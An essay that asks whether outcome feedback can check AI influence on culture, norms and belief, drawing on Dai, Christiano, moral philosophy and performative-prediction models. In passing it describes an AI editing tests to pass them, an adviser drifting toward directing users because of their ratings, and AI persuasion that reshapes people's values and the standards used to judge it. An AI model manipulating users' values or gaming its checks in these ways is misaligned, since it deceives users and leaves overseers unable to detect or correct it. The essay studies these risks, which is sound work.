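# Can outcomes check AI influence on culture, norms and public belief?

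## What outcome feedback is and why culture may lack it

Outcome feedback is information about how good a decision was, taken from what happened after it. A programmer gets it by running the code, and a doctor gets it by seeing the patient again after a month. It is important for AI systems because someone who cannot follow how a system reached its answer can often still see whether the answer worked. But AI systems also affect culture, public belief and norms (shared rules about what people should do, upheld by approval and disapproval). It is much less clear that outcome feedback can check this influence, since the people who judge the results may do so by standards that the AI has changed.

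Suppose that most people in a country take their everyday problems, such as a quarrel with a sister or a job offer in another town, to the same AI adviser. In the first year they think that a good adviser sets out the options and leaves the choice to them. Over time the adviser more often tells them what to do, because users in a hurry rate such answers highly. Its developers treat these ratings as an approval signal, meaning a rating, click, vote or purchase that counts as evidence that an output was good. After ten years most people think that an adviser who leaves the choice to them has not done the job. If a researcher asks whether the advice has improved, they sincerely say yes. They are right by their present standard but wrong by the standard of the first year. People did see how some of the advice turned out, for instance when the job in the other town went badly, but nothing that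 happened in those ten years showed whether the change in what they wanted from advice was a good one.

### Latency and independence

Outcome feedback can fall short because it comes late or because the standard of judgment has moved. Latency is the time between a decision and the outcome that shows whether it was good. A standard is independent if the system being judged has not altered it. The best case is to have a ground truth, a fact or answer that holds independently of the system and against which people can score its output.

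| Case | What shows whether the decision was good | Latency | Independence of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software test | Whether the program returns the expected output | Seconds to hours | High, if the program's author cannot edit the test |
| Drug trial | Deaths, relapses or other results that the researchers chose in advance | Months to years | High for deaths, lower for patients' own reports |
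| Bridge | Whether it carries its load | Decades | High |
| Norm about how far to defer to AI | How well people live under the norm, in their own judgment | Years to generations | Low, if AI advice shapes that judgment |

Outcome feedback is imperfect in the technical cases too. An AI that writes a program and can also edit the tests may pass them by making them easier, and a drug that dulls patients' concern about their symptoms may reduce complaints without treating the disease. Engineers and medical researchers know about these problems and can address them by locking the test files or measuring the tumour instead of asking the patient. Feedback on a bridge takes the longest of the three to arrive, but engineers can get it sooner through load tests and inspections, and the bridge's design doesn't change the weight of the lorries it must carry.

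Suppose people come to think it foolish to overrule an AI's advice about money or health. Slow feedback is a problem for this norm of deference, but a bigger one is that people who adopt it will probably also ask the AI whether the norm is a good one, because the norm includes a view about whom to ask.

Waiting longer deals with latency. After sixty years, we know whether a bridge has stood. But waiting doesn't restore lost independence, because AI continues to influence people in the meantime. Suppose the share of adults who approve of deferring to AI rises from 30 per cent in year one to 70 per cent in year twenty, entirely because of AI advice. A poll in year twenty that asks whether this change was for the better will mostly reach people who hold the new view, many of them because of the AI. A poll in year forty has the same defect, and by then fewer people may remember the older view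 well enough to defend it.

One remedy is to write the standard down early. Pollsters could record in year one what people count as good advice, and a panel could apply that record in year twenty. The record would be independent because the AI has not altered it, but being older does not make it ground truth. The panel would have to count every change from year-one views as a loss, including changes people made for good reasons.

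### Belief accuracy, state of opinion and merit of a change

The problem is more serious for some questions about people's views than for others. Belief accuracy is whether people's beliefs about a factual matter are true. If an AI persuades a city's residents that burglaries have doubled, researchers can compare that belief with police records and surveys of victims. The comparison may be slow and the records may have gaps, but the persuasion does not change how many burglaries took place.

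The state of opinion is what people think, value or do at a given time, such as the share of parents who find it acceptable for a child to confide in a chatbot. A good survey can measure that share without judging whether the parents are right, even if the AI has changed it. Showing that the AI changed it also requires a no-AI baseline, which is an estimate of how people's views would have developed without the AI system. Researchers usually get this estimate from an unexposed group, people whom the influence did not reach, and such groups become harder to find as a technology spreads.

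The merit of a change in values, norms or opinion is whether it was for the better. Suppose that the share of parents who accept children confiding in an AI rises from 20 to 60 per cent. Researchers can follow the children's sleep and friendships, and bad results would be a reason to regret the change. But someone still has to weigh a child's comfort tonight against the skill of confiding in other people, and the AI may have changed how parents weigh the two. Philosophers dispute whether values can be true or false. If they can, merit may have a ground truth too, but there is no agreed way to infer it from events. Merit may therefore lack any independent standard, unlike belief accuracy and the state of opinion.

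Many real disputes mix the three. A campaign to raise trust in AI medical advice might give people more accurate beliefs about error rates and also make them less willing to seek a second opinion. The campaign would count as a success in an evaluation that scored only the beliefs.

### How the worry arose in AI safety

AI safety researchers study how people can oversee systems that know more than they do. One hope is that visible failures will alert overseers when an AI misleads them. If it misleads them about a factory or an investment fund, for example, faulty parts or missing money will sooner or later lead them to investigate. This hope is weakest where nothing visibly fails, as when a population slowly changes its mind about what deserves approval.

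Wei Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) is an early statement of the problem. Trained machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and people can search for inputs that make them fail, called adversarial examples. Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, sees no reason to think that human values are free of the same weakness. An AI that honestly tries to find out what its users most want could in effect be running such a search on them, without anyone intending harm. It might find an option that some part of their motivation cannot resist, or give them, at their own request, a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai grants that new technologies would bring new addictions even without AI, but he fears that AI will speed up such technologies faster than it speeds up the understanding of how to handle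 them.

The other problem Dai raises is deliberate manipulation, which he thinks is easier to test than protection against it. Someone who uses an AI to change another person's values can easily check after each attempt whether the target has accepted the new values or begun to act in the manipulator's interest. Someone who wants an AI to protect people has no comparable test, because it is unclear how to tell manipulation from useful information or discussion. They would need to know whether a change of mind was good, or at least came about in a good way. Cutting off all outside contact would be a defence, but Dai thinks it would badly harm a person's own moral development.

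A few months later, *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, described a broader scenario based on a similar contrast. One can get Bob to vote for Alice by trying many ways of persuading him and keeping the ones that work, but trial and error is not enough to help Bob find out whether he should vote for her, given the kind of society he wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these tasks, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for any goal that is easy to measure over a short time. In his scenario, human reasoning about the future matters less and less compared with reasoning improved by trial and error. Later writers have discussed this prospect as gradual disempowerment.

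Christiano's list of paired goals combines difficulties that are worth separating. One pair contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime. The number of crimes is a fact, and a better survey gets closer to it. Another pair contrasts raising a person's reported life satisfaction with helping that person live a good life. A better survey would measure satisfaction more precisely but would not settle what makes a life good. Only the pair about the good life raises the problem of independence in full.

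In the discussion below the post, Christiano explained why he did not expect alarms to go off. Developers could train a system to act in ways that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. He thought the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the facts that would reveal the trouble would be too complicated for humans to understand. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, doubted that this condition could last. He expects people who have fairly well aligned AI, meaning AI that does roughly what they intend, to use it at once to build better aligned AI and to undo most existing manipulation, such as that of social media feeds designed to maximise clicks. This expectation is reasonable for manipulation that people already resent, but less convincing for a change they have come to endorse, because then nobody asks for it to be undone.

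Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, made a related argument in the comments on Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). Overseers who care about philosophy will think about how their own values might drift, and if they make this concern plain, an AI that accepts their correction will take care not to corrupt them. Dai answered that an AI which is unsure has to ask its overseers, and that the questions themselves may corrupt them. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back risky questions until it and its overseers had worked out a theory of value corruption. Much then depends on whether AI can help develop such a theory, which is itself philosophy. Shah saw no reason why it couldn't, but Dai doubted it would help much unless people had made a good deal of progress first. Dai also proposed a way to recover from corruption afterwards, using a design that refers to the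 judgment of idealised humans. This is an attempt to build an independent standard, but he warned that any corruption from before the switch to such a design would probably remain.

Dai later wrote in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that a defence against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good, and that this could take several decades. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he links the difficulty to a lack of fast and cheap feedback loops in the fields that matter most for a good long-run future. He adds that AI might even slow down philosophy and long-range strategy by convincing people of plausible but bad ideas. In 2026 Fin Moorhouse interviewed him for the podcast of Forethought, a research organisation. They discussed superpersuasion, whether the wisdom of the leading AI systems must lag behind their skill in coding and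 science, and whether a good future needs agreement in philosophy or only well-designed institutions. Institutions might let a society reverse bad changes without settling every question of value, though the people who run them would still have to recognise a bad change.

Dai and Christiano give a reason, based on how optimisation works, to expect persuasion to improve faster than the means of judging it. Neither post contains measurements, and evidence is needed to show how large the effect is and whether ordinary disagreement limits it.

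### The objection that objective and subjective tasks do not divide cleanly

AI developers often sort tasks into objective ones, which have right answers, and subjective ones, which are matters of opinion or taste. The essay *AI working within norms, AI working on norms* argues that this split is fuzzy at both ends, so the worry that culture lacks the outcome feedback available for bridges is not simply an application of it. People disagree about free will, but they can still compare arguments for it. An argument that explains which kind of freedom matters and why physical causes do not threaten it is better than one that merely insists on the feeling of having chosen, and a reader can see this without first deciding whether free will exists. Literary canons have standards too, and according to the essay, they changed partly because feminist and postcolonial critics gave reasons for changing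 them.

Mathematics depends on judgments that proofs do not supply. For centuries mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's postulate about parallel lines from his other axioms. János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky asked what geometry would look like if the postulate were false, and nothing in the existing rules established that this question was worth asking. The essay therefore separates work within norms, such as proving a theorem in an established system, from work on norms, such as deciding which theorems deserve a proof.

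In machine learning, "ground truth" commonly refers to a dataset of inputs and target outputs. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Florian Jaton draws on 30 months he spent with AI teams as a scholar and technician. He stresses that people construct these datasets and leave their own cultural marks on them. A high score may then show only that a system agrees with the people who labelled the data. Such a dataset can be independent of the AI under test without recording how the world is.

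These points count against the view that culture has no standards. They do less to answer the worry about independence, which concerns who or what has altered those standards. The problem is older than AI, since the critics who changed the canon also changed the taste of the readers who later judged them. But those critics had opponents who had learned their standards elsewhere, and there may be fewer such opponents if a handful of AI systems advise every side of an argument. The essay expresses a hope for AI that helps people see and revise their norms instead of flattering the commitments they already have. Such AI may well be better for users, but it would also play a larger part in forming the standards by which they judge its help.

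Some writers think that an AI could earn trust on such questions indirectly. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal of Shulman's. Developers would train several very capable AIs that reason in different ways, some giving more weight to intuition and others to simplicity. They would test the AIs on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the best performers the uncheckable ones. This would check the AIs' ways of reasoning against ground truth, but not their moral conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could ever build an AI that gets the important moral questions right, but concedes that the plan's main weakness is that good reasoning about checkable matters may differ from good reasoning about ethics, where a sound conclusion may depend on starting with the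 right intuitions. An AI with the wrong intuitions could have an excellent forecasting record and still give bad moral advice.

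## Philosophical arguments on whether experience can test values

Some philosophers think that moral conclusions cannot be checked against events, however good the reasoner. Gilbert Harman (1977) gave the best-known argument for this in *Ethics and observation*. He asked whether people can test moral principles in the world, as physicists test theirs, and began with the principle that one should always save five lives rather than one. If a doctor can save either one patient or five others, it seems right to save the five, which supports the principle. But if the five need organs, and the doctor could save them by cutting up a healthy man who has come in for routine tests, doing so seems plainly wrong, so the principle fails. Harman points out that this test compares the principle with our feelings about imagined cases, whereas physicists can follow their thought experiments with real ones.

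Harman grants that people make moral observations. Someone who turns a corner and sees youths setting fire to a cat does not have to work out that this is wrong. All observation depends on concepts the observer already has, so ethics is no worse off than physics in that respect. Ethics and physics differ in what explains the observation. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks that a proton has gone by. Her thought is evidence for her theory only because the best explanation of it includes a real proton. If her training and expectations explained it equally well, it would be evidence only of her state of mind. To explain why the onlooker thinks the burning is wrong, we need the youths, the petrol, the cat and the onlooker's moral upbringing, but we don't seem to need the further fact that it is wrong.

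Observation supports mathematics indirectly, even though numbers don't cause anything either, because physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe. Harman finds no such indirect support for basic moral principles.

If he is right, a country's judgment of its own values is evidence of what its people think, but not of whether a change in those values was good. For example, upbringing and ten years of AI advice fully explain why the people who came to prefer an adviser that tells them what to do now approve of it. Adding that the change was good does not improve the explanation.

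### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon answered Harman in the essay "Moral Explanations". His test, as set out in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009), assumes that if a fact is irrelevant to an event, the event would have happened without it. If the youths had not been acting wrongly, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, because an act cannot change from wrong to innocent while everything else about it stays the same. The onlooker would then not have condemned them. Similarly, Sturgeon thinks that if Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would never have ordered the Holocaust.

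Sturgeon's most ambitious example is slavery, which was already very old when strong and widespread moral opposition to it arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America. According to Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), Sturgeon's explanation is that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America.

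Harman could instead ask us to suppose that the fire, the pain and the youths' motives were the same, but that none of it was wrong. The onlooker would still have condemned it. Sturgeon accepts this but replies that physicists are in the same position. They would still think they saw protons even if their background theory were wildly mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons.

A remaining objection is that the cruelty is the whole explanation and its wrongness adds nothing. A student in a Pomona College class suggested that Sturgeon links the two by definition, which would make his claim hard to dispute but not very interesting. Sturgeon regards the link as a discovery that could turn out to be false, like the discovery that water is H2O. He then has to explain how people make such discoveries, which is not easy, according to the class notes.

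Part of Sturgeon's reply is useful whichever side is right. He thinks it is usually an empirical question whether someone's moral judgments would have been different if the moral facts had been. A man who hates children and condemns whatever they do will condemn them for burning a cat, but his judgment has nothing to do with the cat. We can ask the same question about a population that an AI has influenced. If the AI could have led people to approve of a norm whether it helped or harmed them, their approval is no evidence for the norm, even if moral facts exist and other people's judgments respond to them.

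### Discontent as feedback on norms

The evidence for a moral fact need not be a moral judgment. According to lecture notes from Harvard University (2022), Harman's crucial claim is that moral facts are not needed to explain any non-moral facts. A revolt that broke out because a rule was unjust would therefore count against this claim. In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) describes how injustice could cause such a revolt.

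Railton thinks a realist about values has to show two things. The first, which he calls independence, is that facts about values hold whatever anyone thinks about them. This is different from a standard's independence from the AI. The second, which he calls feedback, is that these facts shape what we think and do.

Railton starts with what is good for a single person, which is roughly what that person would want for themselves if they were fully informed and reasoned well. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, so the milk he drinks makes him feel worse. Later he notices a familiar sign for 7-Up, drinks several bottles and feels much better the next day. After a few more trips like this, he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. Lonnie never learns about dehydration, but trial and error has brought his wants closer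 to his interests. He is an example of what Railton calls the wants/interests mechanism.

Railton then extends the idea to norms. For him, an arrangement is morally right to the extent that it would be rational from a social point of view, with everyone's interests counted equally and all the facts known. If a society neglects a group's interests, its members are liable to become dissatisfied. When they can organise and are not too afraid to act, their discontent puts pressure on the society to give their interests more weight. Railton's examples include rebellions against feudal estates and movements for the vote, religious freedom and collective bargaining.

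This feedback can begin before anyone has a moral complaint. Railton imagines a society that all its members believe to be just, although it neglects some of their interests. Low morale, alienation and weakening authority may appear well before anyone calls the society unjust, and help explain why people later do. If he is right, a researcher could look for signs of a bad norm without asking people whether they approve of it.

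Railton accepts that the mechanism can fail, as when plantation slavery arose in the New World late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. He expects norms to improve most reliably where nearly everyone has similar interests and can easily harm others, as with theft, violence and broken promises. He expects less improvement where power is very unequal or where gains and losses are hard to see. A norm of deferring to AI is probably one of the harder cases, because people who readily notice the benefit of a quick answer can easily miss a gradual loss of their ability to judge for themselves.

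According to a podcast summary from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the historian Christopher Brown argues that lasting and successful moral advocacy against slavery arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, although enslaved people had rebelled in many civilisations. If discontent reliably corrected norms, we would expect several such movements. Railton can reply that he predicts pressure on norms only under favourable conditions, but the more conditions he adds, the less a society can count on discontent to correct its norms.

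### Adaptive preferences

The mechanism also depends on people wanting what is in their interest, and Railton concedes that socialisation can prevent this. People who have learned to want only what their society gives them may feel no frustration. The social theorist Jon Elster studied a similar process in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive. It would be odd to justify keeping the grapes from the fox by saying that he does not want them, since he thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them. Yet he loses nothing if all that counts is whether he gets what he wants.

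A fox that tasted the grapes and found them sour would also stop wanting them, but through learning. Elster suggests that one way to tell learning from adapting to grapes the fox can't reach is to see whether the preference reverses. If the branch drops within reach, a fox that had only adapted should want the grapes again, but one that had learned they were sour should not.

Suppose an AI scheduler takes over the working hours of 1,000 employees who used to set their own. In the first month 400 of them complain, and a year later only 20 do. The scheduler may have improved, or the employees may have come to like having one fewer decision to make, or given up on getting their old freedom back. We can't tell which from the number of complaints alone. To help find out, the company could return control of their hours to a random half of the employees for three months. Those who had only resigned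 themselves might begin to value that control again.

This test works less well when the AI has changed what people want without removing any options. Elster distinguishes adaptation, which happens within a person's own mind, from manipulation by someone else. If the scheduler has spent a year telling employees that planning their own week is a waste of their talents, they may still believe it after they get control back. Their new preference would pass the test for learning even though they had learned nothing true.

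Railton could answer that the employees' interests are still there even if the wants have gone. This is a good answer for interests such as sleep or health. But on his account, what is good for people also depends on their existing tastes and on which new ones they could acquire. If years of advice have made someone anxious about deciding alone, deciding alone may now really be worse for them. The AI has then changed the person's interests as well as their opinion of them. Mathematical models of changing preferences include this possibility. Judging the change by the person's earlier interests would avoid the problem, but it has the same drawback as the year-one record of good advice.

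It is also hard to find out what people would want if they were fully informed. Railton notes that giving them the information may change their psychology and so disturb what is being measured. The same would happen if an AI explained the issues to people to learn their considered wishes.

### Ways of living as experiments

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to try "experiments in living" so long as they do not harm others, because practice shows the worth of different ways of life. The American philosopher John Dewey applied this idea to moral judgments in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he saw value judgments as tools for redirecting conduct when habits fail. In his view, we test a value judgment by living by it and seeing whether it solves our problems with acceptable side effects, and whether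 an alternative would work better. An older version of the entry adds that Dewey looked for the justification of value judgments in human conduct, not in a fixed point outside it such as God's commands or pure reason.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has developed this approach through the history of slavery. Most people today think that the world learned something when it came to condemn slavery. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), she asks how we can know this without assuming that our present beliefs are right. Her answer, stated briefly in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), is to judge the process that produced the change. If people changed their norms through learning or discovery, we have reason to think the result was progress. She says people can discover better norms in two ways, by reducing bias and by conducting experiments in living.

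Anderson illustrates bias with the French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed slavery in the eighteenth century. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she notes that he wanted women to have equal rights at once but was willing to leave most people then being born into slavery enslaved for decades. He accepted that slavery violated their rights, so she thinks bias explains the difference. Condorcet had reasoned carefully about what would happen after emancipation, but only in his head. She thinks people often regret carefully considered decisions, and that we should trust our reasoning about imaginary choices even less.

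American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were content and better off than poor workers in the North. Anderson answers that enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south to ask for enslavement. She thinks that resistance by enslaved people, together with petitions and boycotts by abolitionists, succeeded where argument alone could not because it showed the powerful that others did not accept the rules. She compares such methods to double-blind drug trials, which make a conclusion more reliable without guaranteeing that it is true.

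The experiments continued after emancipation, when Haiti, Jamaica and the United States each tried out systems of free labour (Anderson 2014, *The Quest for Free Labor*). Freed people contested the terms, and Anderson finds that in every case this led to more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments alone would have established. Their challenges also partly corrected racist views of black people.

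The escapes are strong evidence because they bear on the accuracy of a factual belief, that enslaved people were content. What people did at great risk is better evidence of their wishes than what their owners wrote about them. But enslaved people could escape only because they still wanted to leave and had somewhere to go. People whose wants an AI has changed may not try to leave, and if the same few systems advise every country, there may be nowhere very different to go. Competition between societies might still remove some bad norms, though a society can outlast its rivals without being a good place to live.

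It is also hard to generalise from a case whose result almost everyone now accepts. People have marched and boycotted for bad causes too. Anderson can say that resistance by people with little power corrects a known bias in favour of the powerful, but this doesn't tell us what to do when each side sees itself as the weaker one.

Anderson's focus on process should help with AI, since outsiders could check whether the people affected took part in a change and whether critics were heard, without first agreeing on whether the result was good. However, an AI may influence what people count as a good process. For example, they may come to think that a long talk with an AI is better than any public argument. Anderson holds that moral principles are those that people can accept together. If an AI has persuaded everyone to accept a principle, she needs a way to say which kinds of persuasion count,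 which is close to Dai's problem of telling manipulation from useful discussion.

### Judges who have known both alternatives

Another approach is to ask people who have tried both ways of living. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill said that one pleasure is better than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both clearly prefer it, regardless of any feeling that they ought to. Philosophers call these people competent judges. They would be useful for questions about AI, since someone who made their own decisions for ten years and then relied on an AI for ten more knows something that a lifelong user does not.

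But the second ten years may have changed the judge. Mill knew that many people give up demanding pleasures for easier ones. He thought they had usually lost the capacity for the demanding ones first, so he wanted judges who could still enjoy both. This requirement is sensible, but either side can misuse it. Opponents of AI advice can say that its users have forgotten how satisfying it is to decide for themselves, and its users can say that the opponents never learned to use it well. It would help to measure the capacity separately from the preference, for instance by checking whether users can still plan a journey or compare two medical treatments on their own. If they can't, their low opinion of doing so should count for less.

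The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor relies on a similar kind of experience. In his essay "Explanation and Practical Reason", he argues that we often have no outside standard for comparing two moral views, but we can still judge the move from one to the other. The move is a gain if it clears up a confusion or reveals something important that the earlier view had hidden. For example, a son may think that resenting his mother means he cannot love her, and later realise that he has felt both all along. This is a gain because he can now say what he was missing, and he would lose sight of it again if he went back to his earlier view.

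But people can sincerely describe a change as a correction when it was not one. New members of a cult often say they used to be confused, and a persuasive AI could give a user a convincing account of the error they have supposedly escaped. Part of that account may be checkable. Old bank statements could help to settle a claim such as "I thought I made better decisions about money on my own, but I was wrong", but no record can show how much is too much when a user says, "I used to care too much about deciding for myself".

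### Whether a fully persuaded society could be mistaken

Suppose an AI has convinced every adult in a country that it is wrong to overrule AI advice about medical treatment, and nobody remembers why anyone ever disagreed. They could be wrong about facts, such as how often the AI makes mistakes, but whether they could also be wrong about the norm depends on what moral truth is.

Moral realists say that a society could be wrong about morality even if all its members agreed. On many realist views, the basic moral facts are stance-independent, meaning that they hold whatever attitudes people have towards moral matters. On Railton's version, they depend on human interests but not on human opinions, so a society whose members all agree can be unjust without knowing it.

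Constructivists think that moral facts come from a procedure for working out what follows from people's moral attitudes. In the philosopher Sharon Street's version, which Dale and Saad (2024) describe in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, the procedure starts from the attitudes people actually have. On this view, the persuaded country could be mistaken if its citizens still held other values, such as informed consent, that conflict with the new norm on reflection. But if the AI had also changed those values so that they all fit together, there might be no mistake to find. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. If our attitudes had been different, the rules of etiquette would have been different too, and we would not have been getting them wrong. Kantian constructivists can resist this conclusion because they think the procedure places some limits on any rational person, whatever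 their starting values.

A relativist holds that moral claims are true or false only relative to a moral framework. Harman defended a form of relativism in other work. On this view, the norm is correct relative to the country's new framework and wrong relative to its old one. Someone in a neighbouring country that still has the old framework can truly say, relative to that framework, that the persuaded country has gone wrong. But a relativist denies that there is a further fact about which framework is right.

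### Absent and undetectable truth

There may be no truth about whether a change in values was for the better, or there may be one that nobody can detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* separates doubts about whether moral claims can be true from doubts about whether anyone knows them. The first kind is close to what Harman calls nihilism, the view that there are no moral facts. Extreme nihilists regard morality as an illusion, while moderate nihilists regard moral judgments as expressions of feeling or as commands. Harman thinks his argument makes nihilism a serious possibility, but not that it proves the extreme form.

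Dale and Saad use an example to show that a belief from an unreliable source can still be true. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You have lost your reason for the belief, but you haven't learned that it is false. Similarly, if we learned that an AI would have persuaded people of a norm whether or not the norm was good, we would know that their agreement doesn't support the norm, but not that the norm was bad.

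People may find no sign that a change was good or bad, either because there is no truth about its merit or because there is a truth that the persuaded population cannot detect. If there is no truth about merit, people can still object to the change because it goes against what they care about, but they have not overlooked an error. If there is an undetected truth, something may have gone badly wrong without anyone knowing. That would be a reason to preserve whatever might reveal it later, such as communities that live differently and records of the arguments that people used to find convincing. It is also possible that only the people the AI has persuaded cannot detect the truth, and that an outsider could see it easily.

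In *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, an essay for the democracy and technology organisation RadicalxChange, Matt Prewitt (2024) argues that we could never be confident that AI judges values better than we do, even if everyone said it did. Unless values are merely a matter of preference, people can be wrong about them, so asking users whether the AI judges better assumes that their own judgment is sound. Asking people with a reputation for wisdom makes the same assumption about them. Prewitt thinks there may be a truth about values even though we are too involved with them to measure it.

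He also explains how test scores could mislead us. Developers can train an AI to predict how people will answer moral questions. As its predictions improve, people may start to defer to it, and their answers will move towards its own. Suppose its answers match a typical person's on 70 out of 100 questions. If that person then adopts the AI's answers to 20 of the remaining 30, the score rises to 90, although the AI has not changed. People also learn from chess engines, but an engine's strength is measured by the games it wins under fixed rules. Researchers could prevent this false improvement by scoring the AI against answers that people gave before they had heard from it, though those answers may have been wrong too.

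Prewitt goes too far when he says that we will never learn anything worth taking seriously from efforts to measure AI's moral judgment. A test can show that an AI contradicts itself or relies on false claims about the people its advice affects, as the slaveholders did. His argument that universal agreement cannot show that an AI judges values better than we do also implies that universal disagreement cannot show that it judges them worse, since the people who disagree may be wrong.

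## Mathematical models of systems that change the people who judge them

In Prewitt's example, an AI's test score rises because people adopt its answers. Machine learning researchers study a more general effect, in which a forecast changes what it forecasts, and call it performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes default more likely, and the bank's records then seem to confirm its judgment. Traffic forecasts similarly change which roads drivers take, and recommendations change what people like and buy.

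### Stable and optimal forecasts

Developers usually choose the model with the lowest average error on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the data that result when people act on the forecasts of a model with settings θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ).

A model's performative risk is measured on the data that its own use would produce, and a model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first model's use produces. A developer who retrains a stable model on the latest data gets the same model, so those data give the developer no reason to change it.

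A simplified version of the paper's coin example, with illustrative numbers, shows how a stable forecast differs from an optimal one. Suppose a coin would land heads 70 per cent of the time, but each point by which a forecast is above or below 50 per cent raises or lowers that chance by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable, because it raises the chance of heads by 5 points to 75 per cent. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest average squared error, is about 83 per cent, although the coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time. Its error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable forecast, because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable. Neither definition depends on whether heads is a good result.

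Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if small changes to the model cause small enough changes in the data, and if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). If any one of these assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. It may also settle on a bad model, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, describe a case in which retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk.

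### Errors that shrink as influence grows

A hypothetical forecast of public opinion shows why this is a problem for outcome feedback. Suppose 30 per cent of people would support a policy without an AI forecast, and an AI publishes a forecast of 50 per cent. Let actual support be (1 − b) × 0.30 + b × 0.50, where b is the AI's influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| Influence b | Forecast | Actual support | Error |
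|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

As the AI's influence grows, the forecast error that would expose it shrinks. If the AI had no influence, any decent poll would show that the forecast was wrong. At b = 0.9 the error is 2 points, which is within the margin of error of about 3 points for a poll of 1,000 people. Such a poll would still measure current opinion correctly, since 48 per cent of people do support the policy, but it cannot show that only 30 per cent would have done so without the AI.

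Feedback can still correct the forecast, though slowly, if people's underlying views don't change. At b = 0.9, if the AI publishes the latest poll result as its forecast each year, the gap between support and 30 per cent shrinks by a tenth each time, so support is still about 37 per cent after the tenth forecast. But if people come to hold the new view themselves, 48 per cent becomes the new starting point and opinion doesn't return towards 30 per cent. At b = 1, every forecast is stable, whatever people thought before.

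Social scientists knew of this problem long before machine learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some forecasts can influence events and still come true. Perdomo proves that algorithms can find such forecasts efficiently, however people react to them, as long as the outcomes stay within a fixed range.

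His forecasts are calibrated, so events he gives a 70 per cent chance, for example, happen 70 per cent of the time. They can also be calibrated within many subgroups at once. Someone who saw only the forecasts and the results might think he had no influence and was, in Perdomo's words, "just a great predictor".

Perdomo also shows that passing these tests guarantees very little. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and very slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible. Forecasting 0 or 100 per cent would cut the error to 0.01, because the event would then almost never or almost always happen.

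Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer events, and that people need to rethink what forecasts are for. Steering is sensible for heart disease, which everyone wants to reduce. But if the forecast is about whether a citizen will support a policy, the forecaster can minimize error by getting nearly everyone to support the policy or nearly everyone to oppose it. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers in the field look for algorithms whose models work well on the data they induce. An AI could meet this standard with almost any public opinion, as long as the opinion was predictable.

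### Bob and the conspiracy videos

A model for assessing whether a change was good has to include how people evaluate what happens to them, which the AI may also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents such a model. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts step by step. A Markov decision process has a set of states of the world S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how actions change the state, and a reward function R that scores each step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, has the highest expected total reward.

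In a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, the reward function can change as well. A DR-MDP is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. Each θ in Θ is a possible cognitive state of the person, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge the AI's actions. R_θ is the reward function of a person in state θ, and T now determines the person's next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under the reward functions of all the cognitive states the person could reach.

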